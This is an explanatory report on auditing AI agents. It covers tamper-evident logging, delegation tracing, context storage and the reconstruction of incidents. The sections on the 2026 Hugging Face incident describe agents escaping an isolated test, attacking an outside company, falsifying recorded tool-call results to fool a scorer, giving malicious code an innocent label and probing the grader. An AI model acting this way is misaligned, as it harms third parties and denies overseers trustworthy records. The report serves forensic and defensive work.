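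Each log looked complete on its own, and the reviewer found the mismatches only by comparing them. The unmatched call may have failed on the way, or it may never have happened. The two unmatched requests are more worrying, because either the agent reached the calendar by a route the hooks do not cover or another program was using its credentials.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) base their design on such comparisons in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The user's side, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records, and the service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful telemetry (data for monitoring a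 system) but cannot by themselves settle a dispute with a third party.

A second log can capture events that the first misses. If the harness misses 2% of events, the service misses 3%, and their failures are independent, both miss only 0.06% of events, or six in 10,000. In practice the failures tend to coincide. A script that bypasses the hooks may well upload to a service that keeps poor logs, and the upload then appears in neither log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot help when a hostile service refuses to record what happened, or when all the parties collude.

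### Joining events across agents and organisations

Log entries from different systems are much easier to match when every system writes the same identifiers. Within one organisation, matching relies mainly on the run and parent-run identifiers, together with a reference to the delegation under which the child run acts. Without them, a reviewer has to match entries by time, which fails when clocks differ or an agent repeats the same request.

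Kuehlewind and Birkholz extend this across organisations. All records from one task share a trace identifier, and a parent identifier points to the event that led to the current one. The agent sends these identifiers and the delegation chain with its requests, for instance inside the access token it presents to a service. No participant may remove or reorder the names already in the chain.

Their sample records show how a reviewer might use these fields. At 10:00, an agent acting for a user creates a calendar event, and the record lists permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01, the agent grants a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. At 10:02, the user approves a change in calendar access from read-only to read and write. All three records share one trace identifier.

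Kuehlewind and Birkholz meant these records only as illustrations of the format, but a reviewer who found them in a real log would have serious questions about two of the agent's actions. It wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved the change, and it passed on a permission to send e-mail that no record shows it had. The reviewer would notice either problem only by comparing records.

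Parent and child logs should link to each other. In *Agentic process evidence*, a child's log may identify its parent, but if that log disappears, the parent's log may contain no sign that it existed. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, Sharif requires the parent's delegation record to list each child session, so a lost log leaves a visible gap.

Delegation identifiers trace authority, but information can reach an agent by a different route. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore keeps two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from. A user may authorise an agent to read her inbox without authorising it to follow instructions in a stranger's message. If the agent follows them anyway, a reviewer who checks only the delegation chain will find every step properly authorised.

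All this assumes that the records survive and that somebody can gather them. Usually, each agent keeps its own short-lived logs in its own format, and nothing marks them as parts of one decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this evidence fragmentation. The reason an action was permitted may exist only in a prompt that the software discards when the task ends.

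Solozobov compares four kinds of automated system by which of six groups of evidence each produces through its design alone. A rule engine fully produces five of the six and a system of agents produces none. These scores are one author's analytical judgements and describe systems without extra instrumentation. As a remedy, Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the policy and constraints it checked, what it delegated and what it returned, with identifiers that link parent and child.

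Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that an outside service could use shared identifiers to infer the rough size and structure of a company's workflow and who took part in it. They suggest replacing the delegation chain at the company's boundary with an identifier that only the company can translate. An auditor then cannot follow the chain without the company's help, so the parties should agree on access before anything goes wrong.

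### OpenTelemetry and the IETF drafts

Many organisations already have software that passes trace identifiers around. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for software performance data. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and identifiers that place it within a larger trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool.

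These spans are a reasonable basic structure for an audit log, but the conventions still have the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor's account of their history, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search under the old name would miss newer records. An organisation that builds on the conventions should store their version number with each entry and check its own sampling settings. Engineers often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but may discard a run that a customer later complains about.

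The spans also lack several facts that an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with deliberate faults such as a faked source or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. With OpenTelemetry spans alone, their checks detected 23.3% of the violations and wrongly flagged 35% of the sound runs, because the spans held no lasting record of approvals. With Shah and Kathrotia's own fuller records, the checks detected 98.3% and raised no false alarms. The test is good evidence of which facts the spans omit, but Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fuller records, so it is weak evidence of how either log would perform on real failures.

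Neither of the IETF drafts is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is valid for at most six months and carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Kuehlewind and Birkholz published their first version in May 2026 and revised it on 7 September under the title *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The revision, an individual draft, expires on 11 March 2027. The second version of Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it for the standards track, which does not imply IETF endorsement.

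A working group has adopted a related draft, IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, as its own work. A working group may also take up auditing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz are among the proponents of IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal to form a group on the subject.

In the meantime, implementers can borrow ideas from both drafts without committing to their field names. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe their own field names as placeholders. Sharif's format is more complete, but it prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit records and stores fingerprints of them instead. Anyone who adopts it needs to store the text separately so that reviewers can see, for example, what an e-mail said.

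### Storing a context that keeps growing

Saving the text raises a problem of volume, because the harness sends the model a longer input at every step. Take a run of 40 steps in which the context, meaning everything the model receives as input, grows by 2,500 tokens a step. (A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English.) If the log saves the whole context each time, it stores

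2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,500 × 820 = 2,050,000 tokens.

If an agent's run has 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, a log that saves only what each step added stores 40 × 2,500 = 100,000 tokens. A log that saves every request in full is 20.5 times as large, because each request repeats the earlier steps. For a run of n steps the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so it grows as runs get longer. At four bytes a token, a company with a million 40-step runs a day would store about 8.2 terabytes daily if it logged full requests and 0.4 if it logged only the additions. A simple proxy on the model traffic logs full requests by default.

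The smaller log, which stores just the text added at each step, is enough only if the harness never removes or changes earlier text in the context. A reader reconstructs the context at step 30 by joining the first 30 additions. If the harness replaced steps 1 to 20 with a summary at step 25, the reconstruction is wrong because it includes text that the model no longer had. An investigator might then conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that the harness had in fact removed.

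One way to avoid this is to store each piece of text once and record, at every step, the list of pieces in the context. If the log identifies each piece by a 32-byte fingerprint, the lists for all 40 steps contain 820 entries and take up about 26 kilobytes. When the harness cuts or summarises the context, the next list changes to match.

When a summary replaces earlier text, the log should also keep the original text, the summary, a record of which pieces were replaced, and the model and prompt that produced the summary. Shah and Kathrotia suggest also listing the user's constraints and important identifiers, such as file names and order numbers, before and after each summary. They cite a test in which summarising methods kept, on average, 17% of users' constraints. Software can check the identifiers by matching text, but checking whether a paraphrase preserved a constraint such as "do not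 contact the client" takes another model call, whose prompt and output should also be logged.

Some harnesses replace an old tool result with a short placeholder instead of a summary, so the log needs a pointer from the placeholder to the original. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the log should keep the exact context the agent passed on, the sub-agent's permissions, and the result it returned.

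Rollbacks are harder to log. After a failed attempt, a harness may restore the files and remove the failed steps from the conversation, but the server that runs the model may still hold a cache of intermediate calculations from the removed text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with seven families of open models in which leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the discarded text. In such cases, even a perfect copy of the model's input would not explain its output. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which cache the server used after a rollback, or noting that the provider does not reveal it.

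These records take little space or time to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's prototype they averaged 524 bytes each, and writing one added between 12.5 and 81.6 millionths of a second at the median, with summaries the slowest. In simulated faulty runs, the share in which the analysis found the exact step at fault fell from 98.3% to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text. Without the links between pieces of content, it fell to 48.3%. Screenshots take much more space. A thousand of them can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, and a changing web page may be impossible to capture again.

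### Hash chains

A complete log is of little use in a dispute if someone could have altered it unnoticed. The basic protection is a hash function, written H, which computes a fingerprint called a hash from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one.

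A hash chain computes each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, and || joins the two pieces of data before hashing. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose an agent's log has three records, and an employee later changes "blocked" to "allowed" in the second. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

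| Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r_1: 14:00, agent read customer file 118 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| r_2: 14:01, policy check blocked e-mail (now "allowed") | b903 | e64f |
| r_3: 14:02, agent sent e-mail | 52da | 0b77 |

A reader who recomputes the chain gets 7c1e for the first record, which matches the log. The second record gives e64f, but the log has b903, so the reader knows that something changed at that point. If the employee also replaces b903 with e64f, the mismatch moves to the third record, because H(e64f || r_3) is 0b77 and the log still has 52da.

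Sharif uses a similar formula, in which each record contains the hash of the entire previous record. The formula leaves some details to implementers, such as the order of a record's fields. Two programs that order the fields differently will get different hashes for the same record, so Sharif prescribes one exact way to write each record before hashing it.

The end of the chain is also vulnerable. In Sharif's format, no later record holds the last record's hash, so the chain alone does not protect it. Someone can delete records from the end, and the remaining ones will still verify. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that includes the number of entries. If the closing record is missing, either the session crashed or someone deleted it, and an organisation that treats every such case as a crash loses the protection.

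In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a scheme to protect earlier log entries from an attacker who takes over the logging machine. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation, and erases the old one. The attacker finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can use it to check every entry.

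### When one party controls the whole log

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects entries made before the break-in, but not from an operator who controlled both machines from the beginning. Likewise, the employee in the example could replace both b903 and 52da with the recomputed values, and the altered chain would pass every check. Recomputing even a long chain is quick. The edit would be detectable only if somebody else had kept a copy of 52da.

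The recorder can digitally sign each entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, so a person without the private key cannot produce a convincing replacement. But an operator who holds the private key can still rewrite the log and sign the new entries. Sharif recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key, although elsewhere the draft accepts only signatures made with the agent's key. The next version will have to reconcile these two rules.

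A stronger protection is to give someone other than the log's keeper enough information to notice a change. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the keeper may be dishonest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. These proofs are slow with a plain hash chain, because an auditor confirming an old record has to recompute every hash from that record to the end of the log.

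Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree. For a log of four records, the software hashes each record to get a, b, c and d, hashes these in pairs to get H(a || b) and H(c || d), then hashes those two together to get the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the keeper supplies d and H(a || b). The auditor hashes the third record to get c, hashes c with d to get H(c || d), then hashes H(a || b) with that result and checks that this gives the root.

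Each extra level doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, about 20 hashes (640 bytes) prove that one record is among a million. *Right to History* reports 448-byte proofs for a log of 10,000 entries in its prototype, PunkGo, which is the expected 14 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

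Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, put this idea into wide use. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that the system uses Merkle trees. Anyone can check whether a certificate is in the logs, and observers can compare the roots they have received. A dishonest keeper could show one version of a log to the auditor and another to a customer. Because each version would be consistent in itself, only a comparison of the roots would reveal the fraud.

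An agent's log is usually private, but its root reveals almost nothing about its contents, so the operator can send the root to an outside witness such as an auditor, a customer or a public timestamping service. The operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last root was sent, so hourly roots leave up to an hour of records unprotected. Kuehlewind and Birkholz go further and propose registering consequential records with an outside transparency log before they leave the operator's systems, or as soon as the network allows. If that service might itself be compromised, they recommend using several services and checking that they agree.

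Outside timestamps also make Sharif's timing rule easier to check. The recorder itself sets the field that marks an entry as written before the action, so the field alone doesn't prove the order. But if a timestamping service received the entry's hash at 14:01 and the mail server logged the message at 14:02, an investigator has independent evidence of the order.

PunkGo, which has no witness, runs on the user's own computer and protects the log from agents. However, *Right to History* acknowledges that anyone with full control of the computer could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree. In a dispute, the user who offers the log as proof usually has that control. Publishing the tree's roots elsewhere would help. PunkGo can export them, but it does not yet give outsiders a way to compare them.

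People's rights to have personal data erased are another reason to keep the text itself out of this permanent structure.

### What an intact log cannot show

A log that passes all these checks may still be missing events. *Agentic process evidence* notes that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record includes every relevant fact. A Merkle tree can prove that a record is present, but it cannot prove that an upload never happened, because an unrecorded event has no hash. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, but an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the numbering.

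The best available remedy is to block any action that has not been logged. For example, a mail server could refuse any message from an agent that lacks a receipt from the log store. An unlogged message would then have to leave by some other route, and the organisation could concentrate on closing those routes. The drawback is that agents stop working whenever the log store does. Stopping is probably right for a payment, but it may not be worth the disruption for a search of public web pages.

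Integrity checks don't show whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a customer database returns an outdated address, the log will preserve the error. If an approver clicks "reviewed" without reading anything, the log will still preserve the entry "reviewed". For a reasoning trace, the hash shows that the model produced that text at that point in the run, but gives no evidence that the text describes why the model acted.

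## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

Even with a complete and intact log, someone still has to work out what happened from the entries, often weeks later and after a complaint. The work goes best in a set order. Investigators identify the outcome in question, collect every log related to it, align the clocks and identifiers, and build a timeline. They then trace the inputs, establish who had authority, test rival explanations and state what remains unknown. Investigators who start with an explanation tend to collect the records that fit it.

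### A referral that left out a blood test

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to draft referral letters. Dr Lind asks it to refer a patient with stomach pain to a hospital specialist. The letter leaves out a low haemoglobin result, which can be a sign of bleeding, and Dr Lind approves it in six seconds. The hospital books a routine appointment. Three weeks later the patient collapses, and her family asks why nobody told the hospital about the blood test.

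The table lists ten records from this invented case. Each time comes from the clock of the system that wrote the record.

| No. | Time | Written by | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:05 | Harness | Dr Lind asks for a referral for patient 318 "with relevant recent results"; deployment D12 |
| 2 | 09:04:50 | Laboratory | Releases haemoglobin result for patient 318: 84 g/L, flagged low |
| 3 | 09:02:16 | Harness | Sends call C1 for 90 days of results under Dr Lind's grant, valid until 18:00 |
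| 4 | 09:05:16 | Laboratory | Receives C1 and returns 23 results |
| 5 | 09:02:17 | Harness | Stores the 23 results as text P1, including the haemoglobin |
| 6 | 09:02:58 | Harness | Adds 40 old letters (P2) and shortens earlier text to summary S1: "Kidney and thyroid tests normal" |
| 7 | 09:03:20 | Harness | Model writes letter L1. Input: instruction, S1, P2. Reasoning trace: "Recent bloods normal. Keep it short." |
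| 8 | 09:10:00 | Harness | Shows Dr Lind L1 (212 words), with the results panel closed |
| 9 | 09:10:06 | Harness | Dr Lind approves L1 without changes |
| 10 | 09:10:09 | Hospital | Receives the letter; its fingerprint matches L1 |

The investigators begin by deciding exactly which outcome to explain. They ask why the letter that reached the hospital omitted the haemoglobin result, since "What went wrong with this patient?" is too broad to answer from any log. They get the letter from the hospital, because the clinic's copy might be a later version. The fingerprint of the hospital's copy matches the one in record 10, which shows that the hospital received exactly what the agent wrote.

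Next the investigators collect the logs from the harness, the laboratory and the hospital, since each covers part of what happened. They also collect the clinic's release records, which show who approved deployment D12 and with what settings. They list any system that should have had a log but didn't.

The next step is to reconcile the clocks, because the raw times appear impossible. The laboratory's log shows the result released at 09:04:50, but the harness had already stored it by 09:02:17. Call C1 appears in both logs, at 09:02:16 in the harness's and 09:05:16 in the laboratory's, so the laboratory's clock is about three minutes ahead of the harness's. On the harness's clock, the laboratory released the result at 09:01:50, 26 seconds before the agent asked for it. Without this correction, somebody might have concluded that the result arrived too late to include, or that the clinic had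 tampered with the log.

After correcting the times, the investigators can put the records in order. The timeline shows a gap of nearly seven minutes between the draft and the approval screen. Dr Lind was probably seeing another patient, but the report should mention the gap because something unrecorded could have happened during it.

Tracing the inputs means working backwards from the letter. The model wrote it in record 7, when its input contained the instruction, the summary S1 and the old letters. The harness had already replaced the full results, P1, with S1 to make room for the old letters, and S1 mentioned only the kidney and thyroid tests.

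Authority is simpler to establish here. Nobody exceeded their permissions, since the agent read the results under a grant that was valid at the time and the letter was sent only after Dr Lind approved it.

The investigators can now test rival explanations against the records:

- The result came too late. Records 2 to 5 rule this out once the clocks agree.
- The agent never received the result. Record 5 rules this out.
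- The model had the result and ignored it. Record 7 rules this out for the step that wrote the letter.
- Dr Lind deleted it. Records 9 and 10 rule this out.
- The harness's summary dropped it. Records 6 and 7 fit this explanation.

The last explanation is the best one, but the records don't prove that the summary caused the omission. The trace includes "Keep it short", so the model might have left out the haemoglobin even if it had the number. A good report states this uncertainty as plainly as its findings, along with other unknowns, such as whether Dr Lind had already seen the result elsewhere and whether the hospital would have acted sooner on a fuller letter.

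### The same log with two fields missing

A reduced version of this log would omit the list of inputs in record 7 and the description of the screen in record 8. It would keep everything else, including the full text of the results and the letter.

| Question | Full log | With the two fields missing |
|---|---|---|
| Had the laboratory released the result in time? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent receive it? | Yes | Yes |
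| Did the model have it when it wrote the letter? | No | Unknown |
| Did Dr Lind change the draft? | No | No |
| How long did she take to approve it? | Six seconds | Six seconds |
| Could she see the result on the approval screen? | Only by opening the panel | Unknown |

Without the input list, investigators know that the agent received the result and then left it out of the letter. They also know that the harness shortened some text, but not whether the input still contained the full results. They would probably conclude that the model ignored an abnormal value, and the reasoning trace ("Recent bloods normal") would seem to confirm this. The clinic might then switch models or write a stricter instruction, but the harness could still cut a result from the input for the next patient with a long history.

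The log doesn't describe what Dr Lind's screen showed when she approved the action. Her six-second approval is a warning sign, but the time alone is not enough to tell whether she overlooked a visible result or the screen hid it. Here and in the other case, two different situations left identical records, so the log fails Janssen's criterion.

### Why rerunning the agent is not a reconstruction

If the clinic gives the agent the same instruction again, the second run may differ from the first. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, does not guarantee the same result. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that exact repetition also depends on whether the server gives the same output however it groups requests together. Different groupings can cause small differences in arithmetic that change a word, and one changed word can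 lead the agent to act differently.

The model may also no longer be available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun it. Providers also retire ordinary commercial models, usually on a schedule set without regard to complaints.

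Outside data changes too. Three weeks after the referral, the clinic's 90-day search would return different results, and the patient's file would include her collapse. An agent that saw this data would probably write a more urgent letter, which would not help explain the original one.

A rerun is still useful as an experiment. The clinic could take the exact input from record 7, put the full results back, and run only the drafting step 20 times with sending disabled. If the letter mentioned the haemoglobin in 19 of those runs, and in none of 20 runs with the summary, the summary would be much more likely to have caused the omission. This would measure how the agent tends to behave in such a case, but the account of what happened on the day would still rest on the log.

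### Which step caused the outcome?

Such experiments can be subtly misleading. Mahale shows this with a toy run of four steps, A to D, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The outcome is the average of B and D, and A and C do not affect it. B retrieves a value at random. D is a tool call that copies B's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. In the run under investigation, B and D were both 1, so the outcome was 1.

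One way to measure a step's influence is to redo it and let every later step choose again. Suppose that step A had no influence on the outcome and that a later retrieval, B, decided it. Redoing A makes B choose again too, so B and the later step D each average 0.5, and the outcome falls by 0.5. Redoing B gives the same fall, so A gets the same score as B despite having had no influence.

The alternative is to redo one step while keeping the later random choices the same. Redoing A then changes nothing, and redoing B still lowers the outcome by 0.5 on average. This method requires a record of the random choices, which few logs contain. It also fails in about one run in ten, when D reverses B's value. B's direct contribution and its contribution through D then cancel out, so the outcome is 0.5 whether B is 0 or 1, and B scores zero even though it affected the outcome in two ways.

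A step that always gives the same output also scores zero, because redoing it changes nothing. If the clinic's harness always drops the haemoglobin result from its summaries, redoing the summary step would make that step look harmless. The investigators would have to substitute a summary that includes the result and see whether the letter changes.

Two reasonable methods can therefore name different steps. In 60 simulated runs of the toy example, a rule that picks the last step with a detectable effect selected D every time. A rule that picks the step with the largest effect, with later random choices held fixed, selected B in 52 of the 60. The first rule is meant to find the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and the second the step whose own choice made the difference. In the clinic, these might be Dr Lind's approval and the harness's summary, respectively. Anyone reporting "the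 cause" should specify which sense they mean, since one points to the doctor and the other to the software. Mahale had no working system to test, so it is unknown how often the two methods disagree in practice.

Most investigators will read the log to look for the mistake, or ask a model to do it. Models did poorly at this in early tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from systems with several agents, on which the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. They also cite TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors, and models with long context windows did badly at finding them. Both benchmarks date from 2025, so these early results are not good estimates of what current models can do.

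Researchers replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs of those runs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so neither a person nor a program could have established from them that an approval came too late.

### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face tested every step of the procedure, and the records were far too long for anyone to read in full. OpenAI had given its agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, during which they were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found a shared internal service and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

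Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI also decided which dates were in scope and could redact non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

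#### Getting the right records

The investigators' main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The first transcripts covered much less of the activity than they appeared to. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favours agents whose part in it is already apparent. METR checked this set against 100 random messages from the board. It found 15 that concerned the attack and could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A later search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

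For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for use of the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 random messages and this time found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. It linked six more to an agent in the set, and only one had no apparent author. METR concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost stretches when an agent's working environment reset.

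Comparing independent logs changed the findings in this case. Until METR had the fuller set of logs, it could not trace who wrote and read each message, and it did not know that agents had successfully falsified some tool calls.

#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. So METR looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then estimated the times of the actions in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, step 110 would fall at about 14:05.

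METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times around them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But most of these tests covered periods with many known times. Where there were few, errors could reach hours, and the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main phases of a five-day incident, but too uncertain to establish which of two agents acted first. A timestamp on each call would have made them unnecessary.

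The agents' identities were also unreliable. Agents chose their own names on the board, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. At least 19 agents later posted cryptographic keys and signed a total of 429 messages. But a signature could only show that the same key had signed earlier messages, because nobody had verified who held the key. METR traced messages back to transcripts to establish who wrote them.

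#### Reading the transcripts

The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, then read a selection of the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of their own.

METR acknowledges that this was unreliable. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data behind an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described an agent submitting a malicious code change under an innocent title without explicitly saying that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR still considers that the investigation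 would have been infeasible in the available time without AI help.

Some of the findings are therefore more reliable than others. The sequence of the attack is fairly reliable, because investigators could match messages to actions, and OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026 gives a consistent sequence. Agents set up the board on 8 July, found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the 10th, and were running commands on the company's servers by the 11th. The more detailed counts of what agents wanted or considered are less reliable, because they rest on a model's classifications, many of which nobody checked closely.

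#### When the recorded tool call is false

A log's record of tool calls can be false, though investigators normally trust it more than the model's own words. METR found that agents had broken out of their restricted environments and replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while the machine ran another. In one transcript, the agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

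At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such falsified calls. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents hoped to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. An investigator can still see the steps that set up the technique, and an agent could not use it to read output that the transcript did not show. But after those steps, a reader can no longer assume that the recorded commands are the ones that ran. METR's search missed some known cases, and a more careful deception would have been harder to find.

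A harness can accurately log the command it sent and the result it received even if the machine that ran the command did something else. To check what the machine did, investigators need a record from a system the agent has not gained control of, such as a network log or the log of the service the agent contacted.

The two August reports appear to conflict over whether agents altered the logs. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR states that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts it examined. Both could be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after the fact, or if its graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR examined. OpenAI's report doesn't explain which is the case.

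By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but cannot rule it out.

### How far the reasoning trace explains an action

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR's later view was that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, because many had been given impossible tasks.

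The evidence for this comes from reasoning traces, which METR's analysis agents used to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most expressed both. When the analysis agents had to choose a primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and considers the two motives often ambiguous. The earlier account was therefore incomplete, and the newer one differs from it in emphasis.

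The reasoning traces also showed what agents knew and planned. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which is good evidence that it knew about the limit before the attack continued. Agents that planned to falsify their transcripts described the plan openly in their reasoning. METR searched for attempts to manipulate the reasoning and found none. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were "necessarily logged". These agents may have been more candid in their reasoning than in the record of their actions.

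Investigators can't count on such candour. Anthropic tested for it in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by giving models questions with and without a hint about the answer, then examining the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the figures are no guide to current ones. The experiment still shows that a trace can mislead by giving a sensible explanation that leaves out what changed the answer.

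The trace of a long attack probably reveals more than the trace of a short question, because an agent that has to plan over many steps does much of the planning in text. Even so, the absence of deceptive reasoning in a trace is weak evidence that the agent wasn't deceptive. METR's searches found only rare and faint reasoning about hiding from people, but the agent that labelled a malicious code change "CI diagnostics" chose a title that would mislead anyone who read it, whatever its trace contained. An investigator should compare each stated reason with the action beside it and with the input the model had at the time. In the clinic, the trace "Recent bloods normal" was a fair reading of a bad summary, which only the input list makes clear.

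Few investigators will have as much evidence as METR, which read raw reasoning, although OpenAI let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts. A business that uses Codex can read only a summary of the reasoning. The log should label this text as a summary, because shortening may have removed the sentence an investigator needs.

Explaining why a model tends to behave in a certain way requires comparing many runs rather than reading a single trace. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that reasoned for longer could also be more likely to join in. This comparison gives stronger evidence than any one agent's account could that impossible tasks and great persistence drove agents to the board. OpenAI also reviewed past training and found that cheating and probing of the surroundings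 had increased during runs that contributed to the main model.

METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### From event to discovery to notification

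A reconstruction should also establish when people could have known what they eventually learned. OpenAI publishes enough dates to work this out for the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an improvised board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
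| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI |
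| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Nine days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had run them. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the link, so almost all the delay was in discovery. The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and responders made the connection only when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

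The relevant records existed long before the discovery. Responders had linked the board to ExploitGym two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

Investigators should therefore give four dates: when the event happened, when a record that could have revealed it first existed, when somebody understood it, and when the people affected learned of it. For the clinic, the first two were minutes apart on the morning of the referral. Nobody understood the event until three weeks later, after the patient's family had asked.

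## Reviewing more logs than people can read

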